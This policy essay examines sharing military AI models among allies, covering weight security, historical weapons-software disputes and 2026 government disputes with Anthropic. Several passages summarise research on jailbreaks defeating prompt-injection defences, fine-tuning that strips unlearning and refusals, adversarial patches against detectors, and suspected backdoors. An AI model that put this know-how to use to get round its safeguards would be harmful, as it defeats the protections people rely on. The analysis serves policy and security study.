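Allies may also want to share the computers they use to train models. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the Genesis Mission, which brings together the US Energy Department's supercomputers for AI research. That December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, all of them American. Sofi (2026) argues in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* that this shut out the AUKUS partners. American companies received a detailed procedure for access, while foreign partners got one sentence about exploring collaboration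 "to the extent appropriate".

Sofi sees three options for Australia and the United Kingdom, none of them good. They can build their own machines, as Britain is doing with a supercomputer planned for 2027. They can rent from commercial cloud companies and negotiate security separately for each programme. Or they can hope for occasional access to American laboratories under arrangements that do not yet exist. Sofi proposes offering allied governments the same kind of research agreement that American companies get. An ally would own any model trained on its data, and technical barriers would stop the United States from using the model without permission.

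The article makes a good case that allies lack a route into Genesis. It is less convincing about how much harm this does, because it names no AUKUS project that stalled for lack of a supercomputer. The recognisers in the 2023 trial were presumably small, since the partners could retrain them in flight. Large computers matter more for the kind of model Sofi has in mind, which would interpret sonar and recommend weapons across many vehicles at once. Genesis is also an Energy Department programme, and Sofi accepts that AUKUS was never set up to cover that department.

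But the remedy would require Australia to put submarine recordings, which are among its most closely held secrets, on American machines. Sofi acknowledges that Australians may doubt whether the data would stay under their control. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that some policymakers in London also worry about relying more heavily on the United States. Access to American computing would give a smaller ally better models but also make it more dependent on the United States.

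### More holders, more chances of a leak

The owner of a shared model has to worry about its partner's security as well as its own. Theft of the model's weights, like an unlicensed transfer, can go unnoticed for months.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, provides the standard scale for protecting weights. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and Level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should hold against the routine operations of the most capable state agencies, and Level 5 should hold even when those agencies make the theft a top priority.

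A model used in war could easily become a top priority for attackers. A draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the Level 5 attacker as having skills years ahead of what is publicly known. Its requirements are meant for data centres with guards and controlled networks. An air base has some of these protections, but a drone that comes down in a field has none. Even at AI companies, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

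If the owner protects its copy at Level 4 and a partner protects the same file at Level 2, a thief needs to defeat only Level 2. Adding partners also adds places to steal from, and some simple arithmetic gives a feel for how quickly the risk grows. The numbers here are illustrative, not measured. Let p be the chance that any one holder leaks the weights in a given year. The chance that this holder gets through the year safely is 1 − p. With n holders over t years, there are n × t such holder-years to get through, so the chance of at least one leak is

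1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ.

If each holder's yearly risk p is 2 per cent and the period t is five years, an owner that keeps the model to itself faces a risk of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. If it shares the weights with three allies, there are four holders and the risk rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. To return the risk to 10 per cent, all four would have to cut their yearly risk to about half a per cent.

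One careless partner raises the overall risk more than several careful ones do. If three of the four holders each have a yearly risk of 2 per cent and the fourth has a risk of 10 per cent, the combined five-year risk rises to about 56 per cent. An owner would do better to refuse that partner, or to offer it hosted access, than to tighten its own security.

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but in practice they won't be. Four allies may keep the model in secure hardware from the same manufacturer, in which case one flaw exposes all of them at once. For a given p, the chance of at least one leak would then fall towards the 10 per cent for a single holder. But common hardware might also raise p for everybody, because an attacker can concentrate on one product. Spies also choose their targets, so one holder's precautions can increase another's risk. If Australia improves its security,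 an intelligence service may try Britain instead. The formula is therefore best used to compare arrangements, not to forecast leaks.

### What an enemy learns from a copy

An enemy can get a copy of the model without hacking if a drone carrying it crashes on its side of the front. It may be less interested in using the model than in learning what the model fails to detect. With a copy in a laboratory, the enemy can test thousands of paints, nets and decoys in secret.

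Having the weights speeds this up because it makes white-box attacks possible. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé used the public weights of a civilian detector to design a patterned card. A person who held the printed card in front of their body often went undetected. Camouflaging a moving vehicle is harder because the pattern has to work from many angles and distances, so the experiment shows that the principle works but is weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed in war.

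Having the weights may give an attacker less of an advantage with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Its attacks got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the defences' inventors had mostly reported that attackers' success rates were near zero. Several of the attack methods, including automated search and human testers, required only sending prompts and reading the answers. A supplier that withholds the weights therefore can't assume its model is safe from manipulation, but hosting the model lets it notice thousands of strange queries from one account and close that account.

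Sharing makes any weakness more damaging. If all the AUKUS air forces end up running the same algorithm on their P-8s, a submarine crew that learns to evade it on one aircraft can evade it on about 140. Each country could train its own variant, but the allies would lose some of the consistency they wanted in how their aircraft process the same sounds, and an attack calculated on one variant might still work on the others.

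### How long safeguards last

An owner may build limits into a model before sharing it, for example by training a planning assistant to refuse certain requests or setting a recogniser to report only very high-confidence results. A recipient that controls the configuration can change a confidence threshold in a minute. Experiments suggest that a limit trained into the weights is usually no more durable once the recipient can fine-tune the model.

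In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could bring back dangerous knowledge in language models that had been through "unlearning", a type of training intended to remove it. Fine-tuning undid even the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. Each step adjusts the model's weights once, after a small batch of examples, and ordinary training takes many thousands of steps.

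Leaving the knowledge out from the beginning works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the text used to train 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of that material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. They could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt.

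This success would be hard to repeat with weapons. A model can write good reports without any knowledge of biology, but a target recogniser has to learn what targets look like, and the owner's main concern is how the ally uses that knowledge. Filtering the training data could help a little. An owner might train an export version without images of its own tanks, so that the ally could not immediately use it against them. But an ally with a few thousand photographs of those tanks and the right to fine-tune the model could train it to recognise them.

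Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a language model on harmless examples could weaken its refusals. A loyal ally that retrains a model to understand its radio slang may remove a limit without knowing it. The owner should ask for the safeguards to be retested after every round of fine-tuning, and should not treat a failed test as proof of bad faith.

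### Uses the owner did not approve

A partner can also misuse a model without changing it. A recogniser approved for surveillance produces the same labels when the partner uses them to target a gun, so the owner may not be able to tell the difference from the outside.

NATO can partly enforce limits on how shared data is used. A country that gives the alliance a picture can mark it "not for targeting", and Maven will then keep the picture out of its targeting tools, an officer on the task force told SIGNAL Media. Previously, staff had to remember the restriction. The change should prevent accidental misuse, which is probably the most common kind, as long as everyone works inside the system. But if engineers train a model on tagged pictures, its weights will contain what it learned from them but no record of the restriction.

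Even approved uses can be far from the original purpose. One of the first projects under the agreement between Britain and Ukraine uses Ukrainian data in a system that turns buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor around a British defence site. The UK government says the system will help protect bases from protesters and hostile spies, and suggests airports and prisons as later customers. Both governments agreed to the partnership, so this is not misuse. But a soldier who filmed a tank outside Pokrovsk would hardly have expected the footage to have anything to do with protesters in England. An owner that wants to limit such uses has to write the permitted ones into the agreement, because nothing in the model itself restricts it to them.

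### What the company loses

Sharing code can hurt the company that supplies it even when the company's government gains a stronger ally, because the company may be training a competitor. Palantir already faces European rivals, including the German company Helsing, which released its own military intelligence software in November 2026.

Guarding a model's weights protects only part of a company's advantage. The company also knows which training methods work and which ones failed, knowledge that RAND calls "algorithmic insights". According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and some of it can escape in a short conversation or a glance at a screen. That makes it harder to protect than a weights file, although RAND thinks practical precautions can still reduce the risk substantially.

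Joint engineering exposes more of this knowledge than a sale does. A customer that receives a sealed copy learns what the model can do, while foreign engineers who spend six months retraining it with the company's staff also learn how to make the next one. They will keep that knowledge if the alliance breaks down, and some of them will later work for other firms.

A company can at least insist on settling who owns the results before the work starts. The AUKUS governments finished their submarine-hunting algorithm before settling this. When Horowitz described it to Breaking Defense in 2024, officials were still discussing who would own the data and development rights in jointly developed technology, and what would happen if one country dropped out.

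## What has happened when buyers could not see or change a weapon's code?

As the AUKUS governments have done, buyers in earlier weapons programs left questions of ownership and access until late. Britain bought eight helicopters without securing the right to examine their software. Japan built a fighter from an American design after the United States refused to hand over part of the code. More recently, the countries that fly the F-35 have had to ask how long they could keep their aircraft flying without American data and parts. All three cases concern conventional software, so they are an imperfect guide to AI, but good evidence of the problems a lack of access can cause.

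### Britain's grounded Chinooks

In 1995 Britain's Ministry of Defence decided that eight of the 14 Chinook transport helicopters it was buying from Boeing should be a special-forces version, the Mk 3, with a longer range, night vision sensors and better navigation. The eight were to cost £259 million and enter service in November 1998, according to *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending.

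The problems began because the Chinook's cockpit had no room for the new displays. The Dutch air force had bought Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but Britain's Ministry of Defence could not afford one within its budget. It settled for a mix of old analogue instruments and new digital displays that no other Chinook had.

Before the RAF could use the helicopters, the ministry had to show that this software met British safety standards. Its assessors normally relied on static code analysis, checking a program's text and logic without running it. According to a memo about an earlier Chinook, published in Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010), the method involves difficult mathematics but can find only what a person could, in principle, find by reading the code. The assessors therefore needed the code, but the Mk 3 contract did not require Boeing to provide it for analysis. The ministry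 had expected to argue that the displays were safe because they resembled the Dutch ones, but this argument failed because the hybrid cockpit was unique.

Boeing fulfilled its contract, and the ministry accepted all eight helicopters by December 2001. But pilots could fly them only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where they could navigate by looking outside instead of at the displays, so the helicopters could be used only for limited trials. Army Technology reported that Boeing refused to provide the code. By 2004 one of the main avionics contractors was willing to show the ministry some software data. The auditors warned that analyzing the software would be slow and expensive, and that even full access might not allow the ministry to certify the helicopters, because the older software did not suit the analysis techniques.

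In June 2004 the ministry chose a repair programme called Fix to Field, which would have made the helicopters safe and kept their special-forces role. Boeing's first price was too high, and negotiations dragged on. By March 2007 Britain was sending more troops to Afghanistan and needed helicopters quickly, so the ministry cancelled the programme and decided to convert the Mk 3s to roughly the standard of its older Chinooks. It estimated the cost of the conversion without asking Boeing, and the estimate later rose by 70 per cent, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD’s Chinook helicopter programme* (2009). The ministry replied that asking Boeing would have cast doubt on Fix to Field before anyone had decided to drop it.

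In June 2008 the National Audit Office's *Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* put the total cost at about £422 million, roughly 63 per cent above the original price, for helicopters that would do less than the ministry had wanted. The auditors thought the ministry could have avoided the conversion by moving faster on the Fix to Field programme. FlightGlobal reported that Fix to Field would have cost £85 million more than the conversion, but the auditors considered it technically mature and affordable.

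Soldiers were also worse off while the Mk 3s sat in storage. Special-forces crews flew older Chinooks with a bolt-on night vision package that made the aircraft harder to handle, and troops in Afghanistan travelled more by road. Edward Leigh, who chaired the parliamentary committee, said the programme was "hamstrung from the start" by the failure to secure the source code.

That fairly explains why the helicopters could not enter service in 2001, but not why they were still in storage eight years later. The ministry had also put only 32 of its 100 "essential" requirements into the contract, chosen an untested cockpit, and taken years to agree on a repair. Most of the extra £163 million went on dealing with the missing evidence, but a better-run ministry would probably have spent its money sooner and got more for it.

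The RAF eventually got its helicopters, and declared the type ready to begin operations when Boeing delivered the first converted one, according to Avionews' *First Chinook Mk3 delivered to the RAF*. The ministry later had the Mk 3s fitted with a new digital cockpit and flight control system. This time it paid the British company QinetiQ £5.2 million to independently evaluate the flight control upgrade on the Mk 3 and two other versions, according to Shephard Media's *QinetiQ evaluates Chinook upgrades for UK*.

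The affair also changed how Britain buys software. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* (2009), the government's formal reply to the committee, the ministry promised not to sign a contract until it had arranged access to essential source code or found another way to assure safety. It would count a refusal of access against a bidder. It would also consider in advance whether a foreign government's export controls might restrict access, since a willing supplier may not have permission to share the code.

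### Japan writes its own flight software

In the 1980s Japan wanted to build its own replacement for its ageing F-1 fighter, but the United States wanted it to buy an American aircraft. In November 1988 they compromised on the FS-X, a heavily modified American F-16. Japan would lead and pay for the project, and American companies would get 40 per cent of the development work.

Members of Congress worried that Japan would use the technology to build up its civil aircraft industry, and President George H. W. Bush ordered a review. In April 1989 Bush announced that Japan would receive "only those codes that are essential to complete the project", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Japan Agree on FSX Jet Fighter*.

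Japan still got more than earlier foreign builders of the F-16, who had received data on production and maintenance but not on design. According to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1990), a report by congressional auditors, the Pentagon would release an edited version of the source code for the fire control computer, which helps the pilot aim weapons. For parts that Japan would build or buy separately, such as the radar, it would supply only interface data, which describes how the aircraft's computers communicate. It would not release the source code for the flight control system.

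The flight-control software was the hardest part to do without. The F-16 is inherently unstable, which makes it agile, but a computer has to correct its controls constantly to keep it in the air. The American software was among the most advanced of its kind. It could also be useful in airliners, so the United States was protecting its airliner industry as well as a military secret.

The United States had kept its own code secret, and Japan decided to write the FS-X's flight software itself, although Lockheed, which had taken over the F-16 business, could have written it in the United States with very little Japanese involvement. The aircraft could make its first flight with other avionics unfinished, but it could not fly safely without working flight control software. American officials came to regard this software as the only serious technical obstacle to a successful first flight, according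 to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995). They had little idea how well the Japanese work was progressing. In October 1993 the US Air Force offered to try the software on its own test aircraft, but Japanese officials reportedly replied that they didn't need help.

The prototype flew in 1995, about two years later than first planned. That year the Japanese cabinet approved production of 130 aircraft, by then called the F-2, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft*.

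The estimated cost of developing the FS-X rose from 165 billion yen in 1987 to 280 billion. The withheld code may have contributed, but it is hard to say how much. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1992) had already recorded an increase of about 70 per cent, more than a year before the United States offered to help with testing. Japan was also designing a new wing and radar, and a dispute over technology rights had held up contract negotiations from August 1989 to February 1990. In 1990 GAO expected each FS-X to cost about $61 million, compared with $28.6 million for an F-16 bought from the United States. The difference reflects Japan's whole decision to develop its own version, and the flight software was one part of that.

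In return, Japan's engineers learned to make an advanced aircraft's systems work together. The American auditors concluded in 1995 that the programme would reduce Japan's reliance on American suppliers for later aircraft. The Pentagon objected that the auditors had exaggerated the American contribution, and said it had effectively limited Japan's access to sensitive technology. Both could be right, because Japan gained engineers who could write their own source code even though the United States withheld its code.

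Japan was in a much better position than Britain because it learned what it would not receive before development was properly under way, and it had the money and the aerospace industry to fill the gap. Britain discovered the consequences of its contract when the helicopters were nearly finished or already in the hangar.

### What the F-35 needs from the United States

The foreign countries that fly the F-35 have little control over its software, and most of them could not write a replacement as Japan did. *Access denied?* (Hunt, 2025), an analysis for the defence publisher Shephard, reports that even the United Kingdom, Italy and Japan lack full access to the aircraft's source code. The British company BAE Systems makes important parts of the aircraft and knows how they connect to the rest, but not what happens inside the systems they connect to. Hunt says the code is kept secret because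 a leaked copy would reveal the aircraft's strengths and weaknesses to Russia or China.

Foreign air forces can fly the F-35 without seeing its source code. They have more trouble doing without regular supplies of data and parts.

Mission data files hold details of the enemy's air defences as well as the library of electronic threats. The aircraft's computers use the files to identify what the sensors pick up and to calculate the route where the enemy is least likely to detect the aircraft. How well stealth hides an aircraft depends on the radar and the angle. A pilot with an outdated file might fly confidently past a radar that the computer doesn't recognise.

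American facilities programme these files for the partners. The US Air Force runs a Partner Support Complex, and the foreign customers pay all of its costs, according to *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, a March 2025 article from the American defence news site TWZ. American policy forbids these customers to carry out independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory, but the United States definitively refused in 2009, according to the aviation analyst Bill Sweetman, whom TWZ quotes.

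The files reach the aircraft through a logistics network called ALIS, which a newer system, ODIN, is gradually replacing. The network also tracks maintenance, communicates with the spare parts supply chain, and collects intelligence the aircraft gathers in flight. Some countries, including the Netherlands, have paid for firewalls to keep sensitive national information from passing through it.

Buyers also depend on others for spare parts and repairs. Lockheed Martin holds key rights to the technical data and can limit which repairs customers do themselves. Many electronic components come in boxes sealed for export control reasons. Customers must send these to approved facilities for maintenance, and nobody in their own country knows how to repair them.

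How long would a fleet remain useful if the United States cut off all of this? TWZ's answer is "soon enough", without a number. Any number would depend on things that air forces have good reason to keep secret, such as how many spares they hold. Some invented figures give an idea of the possible range. If a share r of the flying aircraft each month needs a part that nobody can supply, the share still flying after m months is

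(1 − r)ᵐ.

Half the fleet would be out of action in a little over 13 months with r at 5 per cent, and in less than seven months with r at 10 per cent. Stocks of spares would delay the start of the decline, and mechanics could slow it by taking parts from grounded aircraft. Heavy use in a war would speed up the decline.

The mission data would probably become a problem sooner, at least in a war. The last files loaded would still work at first, but they would become less accurate whenever the enemy moved a missile battery or changed its radar signals. Reprogramming can take as little as days, so air forces evidently don't expect a file to stay current for long. A cut-off fleet might therefore still be able to intercept stray aircraft over its own territory for months after flying against modern air defences had become too dangerous.

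### Whether there is a kill switch

These dependencies became a public controversy in March 2025, after the United States suddenly stopped military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. European newspapers revived an old rumour that the Americans could disable foreign F-35s remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied on 18 March that "there is no kill switch," according to an article on Lockheed Martin's website. The company was less direct and referred journalists to statements from Belgium and Switzerland. Belgium's defence chief had "no indication" that a remote shutdown was possible. The Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the aircraft through outside interference with its electronics.

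Nobody has produced evidence of a kill switch, and the rumour is probably false. But the customers' assurances add little to the Pentagon's, because a buyer without the source code cannot rule out a hidden function by inspection. It can honestly claim little more than that it has "no indication" of one.

TWZ argued that the United States would not need a kill switch, because an advanced aircraft deteriorates without support. Portugal's defence minister was similarly worried about limits on use, maintenance and components. The F-35 office also denied this, and said it would give all users the support they needed.

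The closest precedent is Turkey, which the United States, with the backing of other partners, expelled from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defence missiles. Turkey could not take delivery of aircraft it had already paid for. Turkish companies had been major suppliers of F-35 parts, and the programme removed them from the supply chain. This is strong evidence that the United States will cut off a customer, and that making parts for the aircraft does not necessarily protect a country. It is weaker evidence of what would happen to a fleet already in service, because Turkey never had one.

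A cut-off may well be rare, because disabling or abandoning an ally's aircraft would break contracts and alarm every other customer. The United States also depends on its allies to some extent. Britain's BAE Systems, for example, is deeply involved in American programmes and earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the United States in 2023.

Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British research institute RUSI, accepted that the dependence was real but doubted that the F-35 should be the first concern. Many European air forces also rely on the United States for satellite communications, intelligence and munitions. If they lost all of those, new mission data would be of limited help. This is a good argument against treating the F-35 as a special case, but it also suggests that a country could regain control of its aircraft's software at great expense and still be unable to fight alone.

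### Israel's exception and the Dutch "jailbreak"

Israel is the only country known to have negotiated exemptions from most of these restrictions. It can operate its version, the F-35I, outside the logistics network, install its own software and do major maintenance itself. It still needs spare parts from abroad. The US Air Force also lists it among the countries that pay for the American mission data complex, so it may still depend partly on the United States for mission data.

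Israel's arrangement shows that the United States could give a customer more freedom without wrecking the programme. But Hunt points out that Israel is a very capable developer with a long record of modifying foreign aircraft, and that no other customer expects the same treatment. Some buyers would now rather have the right to modify an aircraft agreed from the start, as Britain, Italy and Japan have promised one another in their joint fighter programme.

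In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested on a podcast that F-35 buyers could gain some freedom without American consent. "You can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone," he said, according to a machine translation from the Dutch. Jailbreaking a phone removes the manufacturer's restrictions so that it can run software the manufacturer has not approved. Tuinman did not explain how anyone would do this to a fighter jet, and he may have been speaking figuratively.

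In a short post, *Jailbreaking the F-35 Fighter Jet*, the American security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) connected the remark with growing concern about relying on the United States for software maintenance.

Jailbreaking the F-35's software has serious weaknesses as a plan. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, observes that breaking the locks would not give the Dutch the intelligence and expertise to produce their own mission data. Lockheed Martin might sue, and the United States might cut off spare parts, which would soon ground the aircraft. A government desperate enough to try jailbreaking would probably have lost American support already.

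The Chinook affair suggests that Dutch engineers would also have difficulty showing that their software was safe in an aircraft whose remaining code they could not read. A software crash is more dangerous in a fighter than on a jailbroken phone because the pilot may not have time to restart the system.

Tuinman also said on the same podcast that the F-35 would be better than other fighters even without further updates. This remark is less famous but may be more useful to planners. It may well be true for a while, which is a reason to stockpile parts and data rather than break the software locks.

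### How much of this applies to AI?

Unlike an F-35, an AI model has no engine or stealth coating to maintain. If the supplier withdraws support, a ministry's local copy will run as well in five years as it does today, as long as the ministry can replace the computers. Ordinary processors are much easier to find than F-35 parts. A drone's specialised circuit board might be harder to replace, but the ministry could store spares.

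The model would still go out of date, as mission data do. A buyer that could not update its recognition model would be like an F-35 operator with last month's files and no access to the American laboratory. The right to fine-tune an AI system serves the same purpose as the reprogramming laboratory that Britain wanted and did not get. A buyer that cannot obtain all the data and code should probably ask for this right first.

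A ministry that modifies an ally's AI model could face the same safety-approval problem that Britain had with the Chinook. Suppose it fine-tunes the model on its own footage, or connects it to a different camera, and then relies on the ally's test results for approval. It would be arguing that its system is similar enough to the one tested, as the British did with the Dutch cockpit. That argument is weaker for AI because even further training on harmless data can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues found with a language model's refusals. The ally's results would still help the ministry decide what to test, but it would also need results from the system it planned to use.

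Access to source code, the British remedy, works less well for AI. If Boeing had handed over the Chinook's source code in 2001, the ministry's assessors would have known what to look for. They could have traced how a sensor reading became a number on the pilot's display and looked for cases where the number would be wrong. The same analysis of a tank recogniser could show that the program does its arithmetic without crashing, but not that it can tell a tank from a bus, because that depends on the model's weights.

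A ministry that applied the old lesson literally and demanded "the source code" could therefore receive it and still be unable to approve the system. The 2009 British rule avoids this problem because it allows "alternative safety assurance processes" in place of access to the code. For AI, most of the assurance has to come from these alternative processes. The buyer needs the right to run the exact model as often as it likes on its own footage, along with information about the training data and the supplier's earlier test results. It should still ask for the conventional code around the model, which assessors can analyse in the usual way.

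Whether a buyer can write a replacement, as Japan did, depends on what the supplier withholds. Inference code is usually easy to rewrite. Many states could train a small recogniser if they had enough labelled footage, although collecting it may take longer than writing the software. Few could afford to train a replacement for a leading language model, but they may not have to, because a ministry that loses access to an American model can install an open-weight one within weeks if it has the hardware. Japan had no such option for the FS-X's flight control system. The ministry would still have to test the replacement from the beginning, and it might not like the choice of supplier, since one of the obvious candidates, Kimi K3, is Chinese.

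## Can a supplier or its government switch off or alter a system already in use?

A supplier can stop a hosted model at any time because every request passes through its computers. It can't reach a local copy unless the recipient, or whoever runs the machines, has left it a way in. Two 2026 disputes involving Anthropic show the difference. In June, the US government ordered the company to keep its newest hosted models from foreigners, and the models went offline for everyone. In the other dispute, the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter the copies of Claude on military systems, but in court it largely dropped that claim and argued about future versions instead.

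### Eighteen days without the newest Claude

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They have the same underlying capabilities, including finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies, while anyone could use Fable 5, which had more safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep both models from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

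Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about a jailbreak, according to Masnick (2026) in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, and the order would also have covered its own foreign employees (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The company therefore switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

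The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that it most likely rested on a 2018 export control law, the Commerce Department's main authority over dual-use goods. Under that law, the department can privately send a company an "is-informed" letter, saying that an activity needs an export licence because it may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but it had never used one so broadly. The connection between a jailbreak and weapons of mass destruction is not obvious, and outsiders could not check it without the text of the order.

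In late June the government relaxed the order to let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, and Anthropic restored both models. The company promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models for weaknesses before release. It also promised to assign research teams to keep its models in line with government priorities, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Bove reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

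These terms should interest foreign customers more than the outage. The government had shown that it could stop the models, and it gained early access to their successors. If a ministry in Oslo or Canberra uses the next Claude, American officials will already have tested that model and could have asked Anthropic to change it. The officials may have asked only for better protection against jailbreaks, which the ministry would probably want too, but the ministry has no way of knowing.

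The June order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allies, whereas the Biden administration's abandoned rule on model weights would have spared companies in close partner countries. The first customers to regain access to Mythos were American. Woodward and Rogoyski use the episode to illustrate the risk of depending on foreign AI. It also strengthened the case of those in Germany and the Netherlands who already wanted alternatives to American military software. How much it changed their plans is harder to say, since disputes over the F-35 and aid to Ukraine had already raised the same concern.

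If an allied ministry had held a local copy of Fable 5, the order would not have stopped the copy from working. Anthropic might have had to withdraw its engineers and stop sending new versions, and further use might have broken the terms of an export licence. But the ministry could have taken legal advice and decided for itself whether to keep using the model, while its analysts carried on working.

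A copy counts as local only if the recipient controls the computers it runs on. Many governments run their AI in domestic data centres owned by American cloud companies, or on equipment that an American company manages for them, as Google does with its connected version of Gemini. Washington could order those companies to stop the service, as it ordered Anthropic. A ministry that wants protection from such an order has to check who can log in to the computers as well as where they are.

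### Starlink and satellite pictures

Armed forces had already learned from other commercial services that their operations can depend on a supplier's continuing consent. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and lost their connection near the coast. According to Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, there was no coverage around Crimea, and Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to switch it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson was correcting his 2023 biography, which had said that Musk ordered engineers to switch the coverage off.

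The correction matters for judging Musk, because refusing to extend a service is different from sabotaging it, but it made little difference to the drone operation. Ukraine had built a weapon that depended on a service whose limits it did not set, and it had to ask a private citizen of another country for permission in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon later began paying for Starlink in Ukraine under contract. A contract makes a refusal less likely and gives the customer someone to complain to, but the supplier's engineers can still switch off the service.

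During the war with Iran in spring 2026, Planet Labs, an American company that photographs most of the Earth's land from orbit, first delayed its pictures of the region and then withheld them indefinitely at the US government's request. The company had its own reason to agree, since an enemy could use recent pictures to choose targets. Customers kept the images they had already downloaded, much as a ministry would keep a local copy of a model, but those images couldn't show later changes, such as what was parked at an air base.

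In both cases, whoever refused had a respectable reason. A buyer that plans only for a malicious supplier will therefore underestimate the risk, because a supplier may also refuse on moral grounds or at its government's request.

### The quarrel over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as an argument about a contract, after about two years of good relations. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms of use already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

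In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon objected mainly over authority. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Both positions are reasonable, since an engineer who thinks a product will fail at a task should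 say so, and an army can't easily plan around a supplier that decides which lawful orders its product may help with.

Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an overseas operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and the district court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

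The phone call would have given Anthropic a limited form of control over the system's use. Its staff could not have switched off or altered the software, but a commander who respected the contract would have had to wait for their answer. Recipients should check for clauses that make them wait for a supplier's answer as carefully as they check for remote connections.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The district court later observed that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with it. The government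 later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, but planned to keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement.

### Could Anthropic have disabled Claude?

Michael set out the Pentagon's technical case in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model might "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

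The court in California ruled on these claims on 27 August. It found, contrary to the memo, that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed Claude model and can change its behaviour only by training a replacement. A deployed model's weights do not change, so it can't drift in the way Michael described. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each replacement before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

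Most of this evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector business, who had an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon, which controls the systems, could have shown the court a connection if one existed, and it offered nothing to rebut the account. The finding is therefore fairly strong for the Pentagon's own arrangements. It doesn't cover customers who reach Claude over the internet, as those who lost Fable 5 did.

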